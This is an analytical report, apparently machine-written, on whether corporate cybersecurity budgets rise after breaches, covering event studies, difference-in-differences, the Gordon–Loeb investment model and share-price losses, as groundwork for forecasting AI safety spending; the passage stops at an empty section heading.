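# Do security budgets follow breaches, and what that predicts for AI safety spending

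## What is being asked and how it is measured

Firms spend money on security staff, software and outside services to keep intruders out of their computers, detect those who get in and repair the damage. People often say that most firms spend enough on security only after they have been hacked. If that is right, and if AI companies behave like other companies, spending on AI safety over the next few years will depend a good deal on whether an AI system causes a widely publicized accident.

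The common view that security budgets follow breaches combines two claims, that a breach causes the rise in spending that comes after it and that the rise lasts. One can be true without the other. A firm may double its security budget in the year after a breach and return to its earlier trend two years later, so a forecast based only on the first year would be badly wrong about the fifth.

AI has only a short record of incidents and of how developers changed their budgets afterwards, whereas security has two decades of data. The first study of how cyberattacks affect share prices appeared in 2003, according to *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues. Security and AI safety spending both reduce the chance of a rare, large harm that falls partly on other people. Most cyber incidents cost little and a few cost a great deal. Maréchal and colleagues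 cite a study of more than 12,000 incidents in which the average cost was $6 million and the median was $170,000. Some of the harm falls on customers, who have no say in the security budget. When hackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, they took personal information on almost 70 million customers, according to *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* by Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018).

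### Four terms

A **breach** is an event in which outsiders or insiders get unauthorised access to a firm's data or systems. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand money, count as breaches. A laptop left on a train counts only if somebody opens the files, and usually nobody knows whether that happened. Researchers define breaches differently. Kamiya and colleagues leave out lost devices and insiders. The British government's survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), counts attacks as well as breaches, so 51% of the businesses it counted had experienced nothing worse than phishing (messages that try to trick staff into handing over passwords or money).

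**Security spending** is what a firm pays for staff, products and services that prevent, detect or repair breaches. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), a study of job advertisements, found that firms hire more security workers after a breach, and also more public relations and legal workers. The study calls the security hiring substantive, because such hiring addresses the weakness, and the public relations and legal hiring symbolic. This report counts only substantive spending as security spending. Symbolic spending still needs to be tracked, because a firm can spend heavily after a breach without becoming safer.

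**AI safety spending** is what AI developers, governments and donors pay for work meant to stop AI systems causing serious harm. It excludes what organisations that use AI pay for security products that protect AI applications or control how people use them. The market research firm Gartner (2026) expects this spending to be $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. Some of it surely prevents harm, but it is left out because these customers are paying to make their own use of AI safe and lawful.

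A **salient incident** is an event that draws wide attention from the press, the public and legislators, regardless of how much damage it did. The hack of the Chinese bank ICBC is a borderline case. It cost the bank and the clearing organisation of the US Treasury market millions, and the founder of a Swedish security firm predicted that large banks everywhere would "race to improve their defences". An event that alarms one industry but draws little interest from voters and legislators does not meet the definition, however much that industry spends in response. Attention also does not always lead to spending. People interviewed by DSIT in late 2025 said that attacks in the news had made cyber risk a higher priority in their organisations, yet the share of businesses that trained their staff was 19%, the same as a year earlier.

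### Event studies

An event study measures how much of a share's movement around some piece of news the wider market cannot explain. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the steps. The researcher picks an event window, typically the day of the announcement and the day after, which catches news that comes out once the market has closed. From earlier trading, 120 days of it for example, the researcher estimates how the share usually moves with the market:

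normal return = α + β × market return

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the market and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one.

An invented firm with α = 0 and β = 1.2 announces a breach on a day when the market rises 0.5%. Its normal return is +0.6%, but its share price falls 1.4%, so the abnormal return is −2.0%. The next day the market drops 1.0% and the share price drops 1.5%. The market accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that drop, so the abnormal return is only −0.3%. Over the two days the breach has cost the owners 2.3%, or $230 million if the firm was worth $10 billion.

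If a share's return typically differs from its predicted return by about 2 percentage points a day, a 2-point drop in one firm's shares is weak evidence of an effect. Researchers therefore average over many firms. With 100 unrelated firms, the standard error of the average falls to 0.2 points, so an average loss of 0.8% would be four times the error and unlikely to be due to chance. But firms in these samples resemble one another, and their shares move together. If their abnormal returns (the differences between actual and predicted returns) have a correlation of just 0.05, the error grows to 0.49 points. The same loss is then 1.6 times the error, which is not significant by the usual standard. In the study by Maréchal and colleagues, the average loss appeared highly significant under the ordinary formula, but for incidents taken as a whole, the significance disappeared once they allowed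 for correlation and for the extra volatility around the event.

An event study can show investors' estimate, within days, of what the breach will cost the firm's owners, assuming that investors judge sensibly and that no other news about the firm came out during those days. It cannot show whether they were right. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, object that share prices reflect expectations and moods, and use company accounts instead. Harm to customers does not appear in the share price unless the firm ends up paying for it. A fall in the price is a reason to spend more on security, but it is not evidence that anybody did.

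### Difference-in-differences

For budgets, researchers compare changes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that average yearly security spending went like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with a breach | $10m | $14m | +$4m |
| Comparison firms | $9m | $11m | +$2m |

The comparison firms' $2 million increase is the estimate of what the breached firms would have added anyway. Without the breach they would have reached $12 million, so the breach added $2 million, and the response size is 2/12, or 17%. Looking only at the breached firms would have given 40%.

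The estimate depends on that stand-in. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions it must meet. The main one is parallel trends, which means that without the breach, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, even if they started at different levels. The result also depends on whether that change is measured in dollars or percentages. If the two groups would have grown by the same percentage instead of the same number of dollars, the breached firms would have reached $12.2 million without the breach, and the estimated response falls to 15%. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often lack the power to detect a real difference in trends.

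The method also assumes that firms don't respond before the date the researcher assigns to the breach. A firm may know of a breach well before announcing it. If it starts hiring as soon as it knows, and the researcher dates the breach by the announcement, some of the response is counted as pre-breach hiring and the estimate comes out too low.

The condition most likely to fail here is that the breach doesn't affect spending at the comparison firms. Suppose $1 million of their $2 million increase came from alarm at the breach. The breach then added $3 million at the breached firms, but the method still gives $2 million. The more a breach scares the whole industry, the more this subtraction understates its effect.

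Another problem is that firms suffer breaches in different years. A common regression then compares newly breached firms partly with firms breached earlier, whose budgets may still be changing in response. Roth and colleagues show that such "forbidden" comparisons can produce an estimate with the opposite sign to every individual effect. Newer methods compare breached firms only with firms that have not yet had a breach. Mutallimov and colleagues repeat the subtraction for each quarter, from four quarters before the incident to four after. (Economists also call this an event-study design, though it involves no share prices.) This begins to show whether a change lasts, but four quarters is a short time over which to follow a budget.

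The method also needs many firms in both the affected and comparison groups, because the usual error formulas work poorly with only a few. There are too few leading AI developers to apply it to them straightforwardly, and after a prominent incident none would be unaffected enough to serve as a comparison. This report therefore examines security spending after breaches instead.

### Three traps

**Breached firms differed from other firms before the breach.** Hackers prefer firms with something worth taking, and Kamiya and colleagues found that attacks were more likely at firms that were larger, more highly valued and less financially constrained, and less likely where the board had a risk committee. DSIT found that 69% of large businesses in Britain reported a breach or attack within a year, against 42% of the smallest. A large, rich firm might well have raised its security budget quickly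 without a breach, so comparing breached firms with the average firm will tend to overstate the breach's effect. Some breached firms may also have neglected their defences and already been about to catch up.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, shows how badly raw comparisons between firms can mislead. In its data, from a compulsory survey of Israeli firms, those with more security precautions had more incidents, because attractive targets buy more protection and firms buy it after an attack. The researchers then used only the differences in precautions that went with having fully followed government guidance from 2017, well before the incidents. In this analysis, more precautions went with fewer incidents. Among the most exposed firms, taking all six basic precautions lowered the chance of an incident from 80% to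 42%. Matching each breached firm with a similar one solves only the part of the problem that comes from traits the researcher can observe.

**Many breaches are never disclosed.** FBI agents who got inside the Hive ransomware gang's systems could see who its victims were. The bureau's director estimated that only 20% of them had gone to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). CBS News describes the same pattern across several operations. Of the British businesses that noticed a breach or attack, 40% reported the worst one to anyone outside the business. Disclosed breaches are also unrepresentative. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, found that managers voluntarily disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones.

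Firms that kept a breach secret can end up in the comparison group. If one comparison firm in five had a secret breach and reacted as firms with known breaches did, the measured effect is four-fifths of the true one. Kamiya and colleagues reduce the problem by using breaches of personal data, which American state laws require firms to disclose. The bias in which breaches become public matters less for an AI forecast than for security research generally, because the forecast concerns widely known incidents. A study of publicised breaches roughly suits that purpose, but it would not suit predicting how a developer reacts to an accident it keeps secret.

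**Security spending was rising across the market anyway.** Worldwide purchases of security software, services and network equipment were projected to rise 10%, from $193 billion in 2024 to $213 billion in 2025, according to the table reprinted in ITVARnews' *Gartner forecasts worldwide end-user spending on information security to total $213 billion* (2025). Gartner (2025) attributes the rise partly to the move to cloud computing, regulatory pressure and greater awareness at small firms. Some causes are unrelated to breaches. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner raised its forecast of growth in firewall spending in 2027 from 7.8% to 13.4% because many installed firewalls cannot run new encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Even the unattacked comparison firms in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) had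 about twice as many security products in 2022 as in 2018, although a change in the database's categories makes the two years hard to compare directly.

The size of the trend depends on what is counted. Gartner's table has no line for a firm's own security staff. A survey of security chiefs about their budgets found much slower growth in 2025, just 4% (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*). The same survey found growth of 17% in 2022 and 6% in 2023 (Security Magazine, 2024, *New research shows 12% of CISOs faced budget declines in 2024*). A firm that raised its budget by 17% after a breach would therefore have matched the average in 2022 but nearly tripled it in 2023.

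### What the forecast needs

Six inputs go into the forecast of AI safety spending.

| Input | Meaning | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline level | AI safety spending per year at the start | What AI developers spend on safety now |
| Baseline growth | Yearly growth had no incident happened | What AI developers spend on safety now |
| Response size | Extra spending at the firm that had the incident, as a share of its baseline | What firms spend after their own breach |
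| Persistence | The share of the extra that stays for good, and the half-life of the rest | How long the extra spending lasts |
| Spillover | The change at firms that did not have the incident | What firms do after a rival is breached |
| New rules | Spending that laws passed after an incident impose on everyone | Which rules follow breaches, and what they do to spending |

This report uses evidence on share prices to gauge how much pressure a breach puts on a firm's owners. It also compares AI incidents with breaches to judge how far the security figures apply to AI safety spending.

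For a single firm, leaving spillover and new rules aside, the inputs combine as follows:

spending in year t = baseline level × (1 + growth)^t × (1 + response × share remaining)

share remaining = lasting share + (1 − lasting share) × ½^(t / half-life)

In an invented example, baseline spending starts at $100 million and grows 30% a year. An incident at the start raises spending 20% above baseline. Of that increase, 40% lasts and the rest halves every year. After three years, 47.5% of the increase remains, so spending is 9.5% above baseline, at $241 million instead of $220 million. A forecaster who assumed 34% baseline growth and no incident would also get $241 million.

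Spillover to other firms can matter as much as the response of the firm that had the incident. If that firm accounts for a quarter of the industry's spending and raises its own spending by 20%, the industry total rises by 5%. If every other firm spends 5% more out of worry, the total rises by nearly another 4%.

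## Why a breach would change what a firm spends

To spend a sensible amount on security, a firm has to weigh the cost of protection against the losses it prevents. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model of that choice. A forecaster can use it to estimate how much a firm's spending should change when the firm comes to think a breach is more likely.

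### The Gordon–Loeb model

Let v be the probability of a breach if the firm adds no further security, L the loss from a breach, and z what the firm spends to make a breach less likely. (In the 2002 paper v is the chance that an attack succeeds, and L already includes the chance of an attack. The simpler definitions here follow *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a restatement of the model for practical use.) Without extra spending the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability from v to S(z, v), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. The firm picks the z that maximises

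net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

which means it goes on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad classes of S, Gordon and Loeb show that the best z is never more than 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss vL. In most cases it is far less. Mathematicians later extended the ceiling to many other functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, though other researchers found cases where it fails.

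Take a firm that would lose $10 million in a breach, with

S = v / (αz + 1), where α = 0.00001 per dollar

Here α measures how much protection a dollar buys (it has nothing to do with the α of an event study). The first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach. The last dollar saves one dollar when αvL / (αz + 1)² = 1, so

z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If v is 0.2, the best amount to spend is about $347,000, or 17% of the $2 million expected loss. If v is 0.4, it is about $532,000. Doubling the perceived risk raises spending by only about half because the firm has already bought the most effective protection. Doubling L would have the same effect, since the formula depends only on the product vL.

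The firm's whole security budget may rise by less than 53%, because z may be only part of it. Gordon and Loeb note that z can stand for spending on top of measures the firm already has. If those measures cost $1 million a year, the extra $185,000 would raise the whole budget by 14%.

More risk does not always justify more spending. In the other Gordon–Loeb class, S = v^(αz + 1), with the same L and α, optimal spending rises to about $3.6 million near v = 0.97, then drops to zero at v = 0.99 because the data have become too expensive to protect. In a worked example in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, spending also falls at high risk, but because the example assumes that spending reduces risk fastest for the most exposed data. A set of records worth $100 million with an 80% chance of a breach therefore needs $3 million of protection, while one with a 60% chance needs $4 million.

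Gordon and Loeb also hold the threat fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker choose a strategy too. The defender's best spending is then generally well above the Gordon–Loeb figure. It can also jump as the initial vulnerability changes, so a small change in a firm's beliefs about its vulnerability could change its budget a lot. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they think it unrealistic to assume that a firm facing such losses cares only about the expected loss. Their 37% ceiling therefore can't be used to decide how much a developer should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe.

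### Why a fully informed firm would not react

Suppose the firm knows that v is 0.2 and L is $10 million, spends its $347,000, and suffers a breach anyway. It already knew this could happen, and neither v nor L has changed, so the best amount to spend is still $347,000.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) list the conditions for this result in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*. Everyone involved must be rational and fully informed, the firm must not be short of money, and there must be no hysteresis, meaning that a past event stops affecting the present once its causes have gone. Under these conditions, a firm would still pay to repair the damage. Repairs count as security spending, so its security budget would rise temporarily, then return to its previous level. A firm that is short of money might spend less after a breach, because the breach has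 used up its cash.

One important exception is that attacks often come in bursts, for instance after hackers discover a new flaw in common software. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, work out how an informed firm should respond. If attacks arrive independently at a constant rate, an attack doesn't change the best spending plan. If each attack makes another more likely for a time, the firm should spend more after an attack and cut back as the danger passes. In their example, the firm expects attacks at a rate of at least 27 a year. Each attack raises that rate by 9, and the increase halves in about 17 days. Adjusting spending this way beat the best constant budget by 15% for a firm that began with very little security, and by under 3% for a well-protected one.

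If the danger fades that fast, the increase would hardly be visible in annual budgets. The firm should also respond to attacks it blocked, because in this model they are as strong a sign of more attacks as successful ones. A firm that raises its budget only after a successful breach, and keeps it higher for a year or more, must have some other reason.

### Changed beliefs

The obvious candidate is that the firm did not know its risk and has now revised its estimate. Say that all it knows amounts to one breach in ten years, so it puts the risk at 1/10 a year. The next year brings a breach. The firm has now seen two breaches in eleven years, and its estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. After one quiet year it is 2/12, then 2/13, and after nine quiet years it is 2/20, which is 1/10 again. (Bayes' rule gives these same numbers if breaches arrive at a constant but unknown rate and the firm's starting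 belief about that rate is a gamma distribution worth one breach in ten years.)

Using the first formula for S, with L still at $10 million, the best spending rises from $216,000 to $326,000 after a breach and returns to $216,000 nine years later. The budget can fall even if everyone at the firm remembers the breach, because years without one are also evidence about the firm's risk.

They are also evidence for firms that had no breach. An identical firm that escaped would have lowered its estimate every year:

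| | Risk estimate, breach | Best spending, breach | Risk estimate, no breach | Best spending, no breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | $216,000 | 10% | $216,000 |
| End of the breach year | 18% | $326,000 | 9% | $202,000 |
| After 3 quiet years | 14% | $278,000 | 7% | $167,000 |
| After 9 quiet years | 10% | $216,000 | 5% | $124,000 |

The breached firm spends 62% more than its twin at first and 75% more after nine quiet years. Someone who watched only the breached firm would conclude that the effect had worn off completely, but a difference-in-differences study would find that it had grown in percentage terms. Pure learning from experience therefore predicts a lasting share of 100%, measured against what the firm would have spent without the breach.

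That is surely too high for real firms. A breach from nine years ago is weak evidence about today's attackers and software, so a sensible firm gives it less weight as it ages. Some of the money also goes on one-off purchases. Callegaro and colleagues treat security as an asset that loses roughly a fifth of its value each year. A firm that decides it needs $500,000 more of this asset pays $500,000 to build it and then about $100,000 a year to maintain it. Its extra spending drops by 80%, although it still wants the extra security and still has it.

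The estimate moves less when the firm knew more beforehand. If pooled records from similar firms show ten breaches in a hundred years, one more breach raises the estimate only from 10% to 10.9%, and the best level of spending rises by 6% instead of 51%. Large responses should therefore come from firms with little prior information, or after breaches unlike any in the records. Kamiya and colleagues conclude that breaches exposing personal financial information are bad news about risk for both the breached firm and its competitors.

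### Attention and bargaining power

Senior managers may also have had the information but never looked at it. Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, studied 722 British firms and found that costlier breaches were more likely to lead to higher security investment, especially when an outsider had discovered the breach. They attribute this to firms fixing only the particular fault after a small failure, and reconsidering how they handle security as a whole only after a big one. They also cite interviews in which people responsible for security decisions described firms that preferred to leave things as they were until something happened.

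These findings do not show whether beliefs or attention changed. A costly breach is evidence that L is higher than the firm thought and, if a customer or the police noticed it first, that the firm's own detection is poor. Near misses would be a better test, because a firm can learn almost as much about v from an intrusion that did no damage only by luck as from one that cost millions. If the firm is updating its beliefs, it should respond to both. Shaikh and Siponen note that managers tend to dismiss small failures as chance, which fits the attention explanation better.

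If a breach raises spending by drawing managers' attention to security, the size of the increase should depend more on how costly and public the breach was than on what it showed about the firm's defences. The extra spending should fade as other problems take up managers' time. Some of it will continue anyway, because it is harder to dismiss security engineers than to skip a software purchase.

A breach can raise the budget even if nobody learns or notices anything new. For example, the head of security may have long believed v is 0.4, while the finance director, who sets the budget, believes it is 0.2. The firm spends $347,000. After a breach the finance director can no longer refuse, and the firm spends $532,000, although neither has changed their estimate of v. Shaikh and Siponen make a similar argument, that an expensive breach makes the security team more visible and its requests easier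 to justify. On this account, the increase can be no larger than the gap between what the team had asked for and what it got. Spending should rise quickly, since the plans already exist. But the next round of cost-cutting could reverse the increase, because the finance director was never persuaded.

### When waiting for an attack makes sense

Spending only after a breach can be a reasonable policy for a firm that does not know which of its weaknesses attackers will use, even though the explanations so far have made firms that wait look ignorant, inattentive or badly run.

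Suppose a firm has ten weak points, each of which costs $100,000 a year to protect. Attackers look for the easiest way in and know that only three of the ten are worth attacking, but the firm doesn't know which three. Protecting all ten costs $1 million a year, of which $700,000 is wasted. If the firm waits, it suffers three breaches, learns from each one what to protect, and eventually spends $300,000 a year on protection.

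Whether waiting is a good bargain depends on what a breach costs. The median cost in the study that Maréchal and colleagues cite is $170,000, so the three breaches would cost $510,000, which the firm earns back within a year. The average in the same study is $6 million, and at that cost the firm needs almost 26 years to earn back the $18 million. Waiting therefore works for a firm that can count on its breaches costing about the median. The firm must also be able to learn from a breach what to fix, and still have the money to fix it.

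There is some evidence that firms wait too long to invest in security. Kwon and Johnson studied 2,386 healthcare organisations over five years. One of the two researchers reports in Bitsight's *Security Risk Management* that investing in advance was more cost-effective, and was associated with fewer security failures, than investing in reaction to breaches. But organisations that invested after a breach may have been weaker to begin with, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of acting early.

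A firm that deliberately waits for a breach should then pay to protect only the weak point that the attackers used. This spending may be a small share of its budget, but it should last, since attackers could return if the firm stopped.

### Losses that fall on other people

The calculation above counts only the firm's losses. If each breach costs the firm $170,000 and its customers $5 million, waiting is still cheaper for the firm, but it is a terrible policy once customers' losses are counted. Anderson (2001) argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* that much bad security arises because the party able to protect a system is often not the one that suffers when it fails.

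His best example is cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but not even $1 to stop intruders using it to attack Amazon. Anderson argues that shipping a product now and securing it later is perfectly rational in markets that the first firm to enter tends to win.

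The Gordon–Loeb model can include such losses if L covers everyone's losses. If a breach costs the firm $10 million and its customers another $10 million, total losses are $20 million, and at v = 0.2 the best spending for society is $532,000. The firm counts only its own losses, so it spends $347,000.

A breach does not by itself change who pays for the losses, so on Anderson's account the firm should increase its security spending only slightly, however much harm customers suffered. The increase can be large when the breach shifts some of the loss onto the firm. Lawsuits and departing customers do this temporarily, and the extra spending should fade as the threat of them fades. A law that makes firms liable for their customers' losses would raise spending for as long as it is in force, including at firms that never had a breach.

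## What a breach costs in market value, and for how long

On average, a firm's share price falls by about 1% in the days around a breach announcement. Researchers disagree about whether a fall this small could be due to chance, which breaches cause it, and how long it lasts.

### The average fall

A pooled analysis of 63 event studies, covering 20,936 breach announcements, found an average cumulative abnormal return (the sum of daily abnormal returns over the event window) of −0.95%, according to *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025), which studies crimes against blockchain organisations and reviews the research on ordinary companies. The paper also cites a review of 19 studies that reported returns from −0.8% to −2.3%. The 20,936 announcements almost certainly include many breaches several times over, since Kamiya and colleagues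 began their 2018 paper with 4,533 incidents at American organisations of every kind and ended up with 188 hacks of listed firms.

The studies draw on different sets of incidents. *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) includes only confirmed, deliberate attacks on large American firms. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Dewan and Ali, 2025) uses a commercial database of bad news about companies. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) uses the reports that a 2023 rule requires American companies to file when an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

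| Study | Announcements | Period | Window | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 | 2005–2017 | 3 days | −0.8% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 | 2012–2022 | 3 days | −0.7% to −0.9% |
| Tosun | 58 | 2004–2019 | 3 days | −1.9% to −2.1% |
| Dewan and Ali | 776 | 2012–2022 | 3 days | −$619 million |
| Block | 54 | to November 2025 | 6 days | −3.1% |

Maréchal and colleagues cite a lower figure from an earlier study of American listed firms, in which the average loss from a data breach was 0.37%.

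Half of Dewan and Ali's figure, $309 million, came on the day of the news. The figure is hard to compare with the others because it is in dollars, and a few giant firms can dominate a dollar average. A 1% fall at one firm worth $500 billion costs as much as a 1% fall at each of a hundred firms worth $5 billion. In Maréchal and colleagues' data, the average data breach cost shareholders $1.9 billion, while the median breach cost them $105 million.

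### Why the results differ

The kind of data lost explains more of the fall in market value than anything else. When hackers took financial information such as card or social security numbers, Kamiya and colleagues found an average fall of 1.1% over three days. When they took other personal information, the fall was 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. A simple comparison of the two groups over three days shows no significant difference, because the second group has only 47 attacks. After the researchers allowed for differences between the firms, the fall was 1.8 percentage points larger when financial information was lost.

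Other samples give similar results. Maréchal and colleagues estimate a fall of 1.3% for data breaches and find no clear effect from ransomware. They also cite the 2003 study that began this literature, which found large falls only where intruders had reached confidential data. In their summary, they highlight an average loss of 5.2% for health companies, but that estimate is not significant by itself, so it is weak evidence. A study that mixes card thefts with outages and hijacked Twitter accounts will get a smaller average than one that covers only card thefts.

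Tosun started with 267 attacks and cut them to 58 by dropping accidents, ambiguous cases and follow-up news. The remaining cases were major incidents at firms with average assets of $67 billion, so the 2% fall is a better estimate of the cost of a serious, well-documented breach than of a typical one. Similar firms without a breach had no significant abnormal returns over the same days.

Block finds the biggest fall, and nearly all of it comes from small companies. Those worth less than $2 billion lost 7.5% on average, while larger ones gained 0.4%. Small companies may well suffer more, since a given repair bill is a bigger share of their value. But several features of the study exaggerate the contrast or make it less certain. Block did not subtract the market's movement, so these are not abnormal returns. Fifteen of the 36 companies filed more than once, so the 54 price changes are not independent.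 Block also sorted companies by their current market value rather than their value before the filing, so a company whose shares collapsed after a breach could count as small because of the collapse.

Tosun reports the opposite pattern, with bigger falls at bigger firms. But the regression leaves out the term that would measure the fall at smaller firms, so it shows that large firms lost value but not whether they lost more than smaller ones.

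Some of Block's result may come from the filing rule, which selects incidents that a company has already judged important to investors. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that compulsory disclosure has changed which breaches firms announce and how fast, so samples from before and after such a rule are not comparable. Older averages may therefore be a poor guide to current breaches even if investors' views have not changed.

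The length of the window has a modest effect on the measured loss. For the attacks in Kamiya and colleagues' sample, the average loss was 0.8% over three days and 1.1% over both five and eleven days. Longer windows capture slow reactions but also more unrelated news.

Maréchal and colleagues agree with earlier researchers about the size of the fall but are less certain of it. In one version of their calculation, the average loss of 0.84% is 2.6 times its standard error, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. Correcting for correlation lowers that ratio to 2.1, and also correcting for volatility lowers it to 1.2. This is a good reason to doubt claims that a market-wide effect is firmly established, but it doesn't show that breaches are harmless to shareholders. A ratio of 1.2 is compatible with anything from an average loss of roughly 2% to a gain of roughly 0.5%.

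Dewan and Ali found larger losses in market value when the attack was more severe and when outlets such as the *Financial Times* or CNN covered it. The effect of coverage is hard to separate from that of severity because large outlets choose to report the worst breaches. The distinction matters less for a forecast about salient incidents, which are both serious and widely reported.

Studies conflict on whether investors punish repeated breaches more than first ones. Dewan and Ali found that investors punish a firm's first breach more than later ones, and suggest that the firm has by then changed its management and policies. Kamiya and colleagues found an extra loss of 2.5 points when a firm suffered a second attack within a year, though the estimate is only weakly significant and loses significance in several versions. Both findings could be true, because investors learn little from a second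 breach five years later, while one within a few months suggests that the firm did not fix the problem.

### Losses far above the direct costs

The retailer Target lost 2.2% of its market value, or $890 million, on the day it announced its 2013 breach. It later reported $292 million in expenses from the breach, including lawsuits, and it announced $100 million of spending on better computer systems. Kamiya and colleagues report that its operating profit fell from $5.52 billion in the year before the breach to $3.94 billion in the year after, although the breach may not have been the only cause. Two months after the credit bureau Equifax announced its 2017 breach, its shares were worth almost a quarter less than before the attack.

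To see whether direct costs explain such falls, Kamiya and colleagues examined 21 attacks for which they could find the costs of investigation, repairs, lawsuits and penalties. The firms had lost $24.2 billion in market value, and the researchers calculate that 93% of this was in excess of the direct costs. They put the excess at 99% for a larger group of 75 attacks, but they knew the costs for only 21 of those and in effect counted the rest as zero.

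Both groups also contain only attacks after which the share price fell. Some of those prices would have fallen anyway, so this selection overstates the damage. But it cannot explain the whole gap. The direct costs in the 21 cases averaged about $57 million per attack, while the average three-day loss in the researchers' 2018 paper, which included attacks regardless of how the share price moved, was $439 million.

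The rest of the loss must reflect what investors expect later. Customers may leave, lenders may demand better terms, and courts may award further damages. Investors may also expect the firm to spend more on security, in which case part of the fall in the share price reflects their forecast of the response this report is trying to measure. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found a larger excess loss at firms whose sales growth slowed more, and a smaller one at firms whose boards had paid attention to risk before the attack.

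Kamiya and colleagues then compared firms that had lost financial information with similar firms in the same industry over three years. They estimate that sales growth was 3.2 percentage points lower after an attack, with large firms and retailers accounting for most of the drop. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), which summarizes the 2018 version of the paper, gives a drop of 5.4 points for retailers. Profitability did not change significantly for the average firm.

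The sales estimate is hard to reconcile with the fall in share price. If growth stayed 3.2 points lower for three years, sales would end up about 9% lower than otherwise, which should reduce a firm's value by much more than 1%. Either investors badly underestimate the damage or the sales estimate is too high. The second seems more likely, because the estimate is only weakly significant and none of the yearly figures is significant.

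Credit ratings give stronger evidence of lasting damage. The breached firms' ratings were 0.3 notches lower than those of similar firms in the year of the attack (one notch is the step from A to A−), 0.5 lower a year later and 0.75 lower the year after that. The gap was still widening when the measurements ended. Part of the gap may come from borrowing, because the 2018 paper found that breached firms took on more debt.

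The firms also became 19 percentage points more likely to have the board or one of its committees explicitly monitor their risks, and this effect too was largest in the last year. Kamiya and colleagues conclude that attacks reduce a firm's appetite for risk. However, a new committee costs little, and its existence does not show how much the firm spends on security.

### How long the loss lasts

In Tosun's data, breached firms' shares did worse than those of similar firms on the day of the announcement and the day after. Two days after the announcement, the difference was gone. Trading volume jumped by about 17% on announcement day, mostly because investors were selling. Google searches about the breach peaked that week and then fell.

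Abnormal returns can go back to zero without the share price recovering. Warwick Business School, summarising an earlier version of Tosun's study, announced that companies "recover quickly" from the shock, but an abnormal return measures the change in a price, not its level. If a share falls 2% and then moves normally, its abnormal returns go back to zero but its owners are still 2% poorer. A recovery would require positive abnormal returns after the fall, and Tosun's figures show hardly any. The average loss was about 2.0% up to the day after the announcement and still between 1.7% and 2.1% two days later. Maréchal and colleagues make the same point about their own results, in which returns after the event stay around zero.

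The evidence for longer periods is poor. Tosun found no significant difference in returns after one, three or five years. Maréchal and colleagues cite a study that found a loss of 3.5% over one year. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* cites a study that compared matched pairs of firms and found losses of 15% to 18% within twelve months.

These results differ so much because many things besides the breach affect a firm's share price over a year. Suppose a typical firm's yearly return differs from its predicted return by 30 percentage points. With 58 unrelated firms, the standard error of the average is 3.9 points, so a permanent loss of 2% would be too small to detect. Tosun's result therefore cannot show that the loss disappears. A loss of 15% would be detectable, but it is hard to believe that investors who marked the shares down by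 1% or 2% in the first week underestimated the loss by a factor of ten. More likely, the breached firms in that study were already heading for a bad year.

Tosun also looked for changes in how the firms used their money. Over the five years after a breach, they spent less on research and development than similar firms, by 0.3% of total assets, and the share paying a dividend was about 6 percentage points lower. Tosun's explanation is that breached firms save cash because they have become riskier. The dividend result is reasonably solid, but the research result is significant only at the 10% level, and two or three of the 27 tests in the table would reach that level by chance. Capital investment did not change significantly.

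Five years after a breach, chief executives' total pay was $2.2 million a year higher than expected from pay at similar firms. Tosun's later figures show that average pay at breached firms fell, though not significantly, from $14.0 million to $12.2 million, while pay at the comparison firms fell from $10.5 million to $8.5 million. The Warwick summary is therefore wrong to describe the result as a pay rise. Breached firms were also no more likely to dismiss their chief executive. Kamiya and colleagues found no change in total pay, but bonuses shrank by 5 percentage points as a share of pay, and restricted shares replaced some of the stock options, which gives the executive less reason to take risks.

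### Brands that gained from a breach

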